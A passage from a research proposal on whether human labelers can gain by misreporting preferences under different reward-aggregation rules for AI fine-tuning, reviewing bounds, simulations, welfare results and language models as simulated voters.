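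The bound in this case also depends on the amount of data. With 67 comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, and features measured relative to c, κ is √2. If we set the constant to one and drop the logarithms, the formula gives √2 · √(2/67), or about 0.24.

### Choosing the top response or sampling

Whether a labeler can gain by lying under pooled fitting depends on how the developers use the fitted rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two responses at random, with the probabilities from the pooled fit. They prove that pooled fitting is then strategyproof if labelers almost always pick the response they prefer and the model chooses between the same pairs that the labelers judged. The fit reproduces each response's total wins, so a false vote only makes the model give the labeler's preferred responses less often.

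In the report's first example, labeler 1 lies by picking c over b. Suppose a, b and c are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to that labeler. If the policy always gives the top-scoring response, the lie breaks the tie between a and b and raises labeler 1's expected reward from 0.95 to 1. If the model instead receives a random pair and samples between the two, the lie lowers the expected reward from 0.84 to 0.74. The incentive to lie therefore comes from optimising against the fitted reward, or from using it on different pairs. If answers are noisy, labelers can also gain by answering more consistently than their true preferences imply. The simulation should cover the range from plain sampling to always choosing the top response.

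Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a separate majority vote on each pair is strategyproof, even when the responses do not fill a box. Developers can't hold a vote on every future prompt, but they can predict the votes from each labeler's fitted weights. This rule is worth adding to the simulation for prompts with only two candidate responses, because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again with three or more.

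### Searching for the best lie

A weak search for the best lie would make every rule look safer than it is. An and Du describe this problem in auction research, where developers train neural networks to limit how much a bidder can gain by lying. The search can get stuck on a mediocre lie, so an auction that seems safe in training may fail against a stronger search.

For a single prompt, researchers can avoid the problem under some rules by checking, for each response in the pool, whether any permitted report would make it win. Under summed rewards, the conditions on the report are linear except for the limit on its length, so a standard convex program gives a definite answer. Under the median rule with plentiful data, a labeler can move each median weight only between two neighbouring values among the other labelers' weights, so a linear program is enough. Pooled fitting requires a numerical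 search from many starting points, which should include the lies that worked under summed rewards.

When one set of false weights affects the responses to many prompts, finding the best lie requires a numerical search, even under the first two rules. The gain from the best lie found is a lower limit on the largest possible gain. The average of the exact best gains on each prompt is an upper limit, because one lie can't do better than a separate lie for every prompt. If the limits are close, researchers can trust the search result.

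With limited data, the pessimistic median is hard to compute exactly. A practical substitute is to find the range of plausible values for each labeler's weights, then, for each weight, take the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends across labelers. Scoring each policy with the weights between those medians that give it the lowest score is slightly more cautious than the rule Kleine Buening and colleagues propose.

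### Avoiding a circular test

The theorem assumes linear rewards, and the fitting step guarantees them, so a simulation with linear labelers can't test whether linearity matters. With a pool that fills a box, the theorem's assumptions hold exactly, and a gain above the full bound would mean a mistake in the code or the proof. Comparing the gain with the bound is therefore a useful check on both, but it provides no evidence about people.

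Researchers therefore need another population whose rewards come from a nonlinear model, while the aggregation rules still fit linear weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues have compared suitable models. On the kidney data, adding the square of each feature raised held-out accuracy from 87.8% to 89.1% and improved predictions for 56 of 77 people. If the quadratic model was true, choosing as if people's rewards were linear lost 1.1% of welfare. On Community Alignment the loss was 4.0%, but the evidence for nonlinearity was mixed, because the quadratic model was more accurate but its predicted probabilities were worse. These figures assume honest answers, so they don't show whether people gain more by lying when rewards are nonlinear.

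A labeler can gain by misreporting preferences even without any conflict between people. Suppose a single labeler values short, medium and long answers at 0.5, 2 and 0, and the comparisons include only short and medium ones. As in the earlier example of 300-word answers, a model fitted to honest labels favours the long answer, which is worth nothing to the labeler. By pretending to prefer short answers, the labeler gets 0.5. Researchers should first run each nonlinear labeler alone to measure how much that labeler gains by correcting the model's errors. Any additional gain in a group comes from influencing a shared decision.

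A third population would add inconsistency. In the kidney data, people changed their answers on 6.9% of repeated comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed sides 32% of the time after three days. If people otherwise always gave the same answer, replacing 7% of answers with coin flips would reproduce the first rate and replacing 40% would reproduce the second, so the simulation could use 7% and 40% as limits. It should also include versions in which a labeler's answers depend on wording, since Ghafouri and colleagues found such changes and coin flips do not reproduce them.

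Inconsistent labelers also lose influence under rules that sum rewards, because random answers shrink a labeler's fitted weights, much as reversed labels do. A labeler who knew this could gain by answering more carefully, and the simulation should report such gains separately from gains from lying.

### What to vary, and what would count as failure

A reasonable baseline has 41 labelers, 67 comparisons from each, 15 features and one liar who knows everyone else's answers. Researchers would then vary one setting at a time:

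- the number of labelers, from 3 to 2,001;
- the comparisons per labeler, from 20 to 4,000;
- the number of features, from 2 to 50;
- the share of labelers who lie, from one person to everyone;
- what liars know about the others;
- how strongly the policy favours the top-scoring response.

If several labelers lie, they take turns picking the best lie given the others' current answers, until nobody wants to change. This process may never settle, so the researchers should report how often that happens.

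A liar who knows everyone's answers is a worst case. At the other extreme, a liar knows only the pool of responses and chooses the lie with the best average result over many randomly drawn panels. SP-Rank can help set a level of knowledge between these two. Hosseini and colleagues recorded both people's predictions and the actual votes, so researchers could measure the prediction errors and give simulated liars errors of the same size.

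The researchers should set the criteria for success before running anything. The thresholds below are judgment calls and apply to real pools of responses and to all three populations. A labeler's range is the difference in reward between their best and worst responses in the pool.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The median rule limits gains from lying | 95% of labelers can gain at most 2% of their range, and gains halve when comparisons quadruple | More than 10% of labelers can gain over 5% of their range, or more data do not reduce the gains |
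| The incentive bound is useful | It is below the labeler's range and at most ten times the largest measured gain | It exceeds the range at the sample sizes of real datasets |
| The median rule serves people well | Average welfare is at least as high as under summed rewards when 10% of labelers lie | Average welfare is lower even when half of them lie |
| Pooled fitting loses little welfare | Distortion stays below 1.2 with honest labelers | Distortion exceeds 2 in an ordinary sample of labelers |

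If the median rule passed the first test with linear labelers but failed it with nonlinear ones, developers would have a reason to improve the features before changing the rule.

### The closest existing simulations

Wojtowicz and colleagues have already done much of the part of this simulation in which labelers report truthfully. They fitted linear weights on 15 interpretable features to 2,387 people from Community Alignment, and also fitted weights to people in three other datasets. They then compared four approaches: the policy with the highest average welfare, pooled fitting, following a randomly chosen labeler, and a rule that limits how much any person can lose. Their code is public, so other researchers could add a search for untruthful reports.

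Their results for the random labeler are the best available evidence on how much welfare is lost in exchange for full protection from lying. They measure welfare relative to a coin toss between the two responses. They prove that following a random labeler can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in the worst case. The measured losses were 15.7% for kidney allocation, 26.0% for Community Alignment, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. These populations are very different from the ones in the impossibility proofs. Some people in Community Alignment still did worse than under a coin toss, whether the policy followed a random labeler, the pooled fit or the highest average.

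The data may be too noisy to support conclusions about particular people. Wojtowicz and colleagues split everyone's comparisons into two random halves and used each half to estimate how much each person's presence in the data helps or harms each other person. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidney allocation, 0.39 for Community Alignment and 0.08 for trolley problems. Gains from lying also depend on one person's influence, so a simulation based on Community Alignment can probably show how gains are spread across labelers but not who would gain most.

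In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) compared voting rules on statements written by gpt-5-mini. For each of six political topics, the model wrote 100 statements from the viewpoints of different fictional people, then ranked them all as each of 100 fictional voters. The researchers applied the voting rules to only 20 voters and 20 statements at a time, then evaluated the winners on the full set.

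Their measure of common ground gives every group veto power in proportion to its size. For example, 30% of voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of statements to it and that set contains more than 70% of all the statements. A statement's score is the least this threshold must rise, for groups of every size, so that no group can block it. Zero is the best score. On abortion, the most divisive topic in the table below, a rule designed around these vetoes scored almost zero, while choosing the statement with the most first-place rankings did worse than choosing at random.

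| Rule | Average score on abortion | Average score on healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze, the rule in the Habermas Machine | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Instant-runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0063 |
| Most first places | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

The five rules ranked in the same order on all six topics and on real ballots from a public library of preference data. This is mildly good news for pooled fitting, which follows the Borda count when rewards are unrestricted. But the measure doesn't include how strongly people feel, and the voters were honest. The simulated voters of Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues could be used to test the rules when voters are dishonest.

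Chooi and colleagues also had a language model write new compromise statements, and concluded that these beat the winners picked by many standard voting rules. Their figures only partly support this. Even when the model saw the voters' rankings, its statements had a better average score than Schulze's winners on only two of the six topics.

### Whether language models can replace the labelers

Chooi and colleagues used inexpensive simulated voters, but nobody has shown that these vote like the people they represent. The rules ranked in the same order on human ballots, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on the details of the voters, though the size of a gain or loss probably does.

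Some evidence suggests that models lean towards a typical person. When all the voters were conservative, a compromise on abortion that the model wrote without information about them scored 0.28 (lower is better), worse than a random statement, which scored 0.18. Giving the model descriptions of the voters improved the score to 0.11. This tests how well a model writes for a group, not how well it imitates an individual, but the same kind of error in simulated labelers would understate disagreement.

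Models do better when the task is to apply a stated value. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a GPT-4o judge decided which of two responses was closer to a given value, such as tradition. Across 120 comparisons, it agreed with hand-made labels 86% of the time on one pair of opposing values and 78% on another. A real labeler holds many values, and a simulation would need to represent how that person weighs them.

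Demographic profiles are unlikely to supply this information. Li and colleagues found that people's demographic and psychological traits, including combinations of them, explained about 7% of the variation in harm ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27%. They point out that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation was between prompts. Tuning safety models to individuals improved predictions of their ratings, though large errors remained. An invented persona has no earlier answers for a model to learn from.

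A direct test would give a language model some of a real person's choices and have it predict the rest. On the kidney data, the language model would have to beat the 89% accuracy of the quadratic model with five features. It should also reproduce how much people disagree, since a model could predict each person fairly well by always giving the majority's answer. Until a model passes both tests, researchers can use it to write the pool of responses and debug the code, while taking the labelers from human data.

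### What only fine-tuning would add

A tuned model writes new responses, and labelers' false answers about one subject may change what it writes about another. The simulation can't show this effect because it only chooses among existing responses. To observe it, researchers would have to train one model on honest answers and another on manipulated ones, then compare their responses to prompts that no labeler saw.

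The training data would need varied responses. When Community Alignment tuned models towards particular values using PRISM prompts and ordinarily sampled responses, the tuned models beat the originals only slightly more often than chance. With deliberately varied responses, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. If training on honest labels hardly changes a model, training on false ones will hardly change it either, and the result would not be evidence about the aggregation rule.

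One liar's effect may also be too small to detect. The median labeler in Community Alignment made 67 of about 233,000 comparisons, or 0.03%, and changing that few labels can affect the model less than rerunning the training on identical data. Researchers should therefore start with a coordinated group of perhaps 10% of labelers, use the lies that benefited labelers most in the simulation, and repeat each training run several times with different random seeds.
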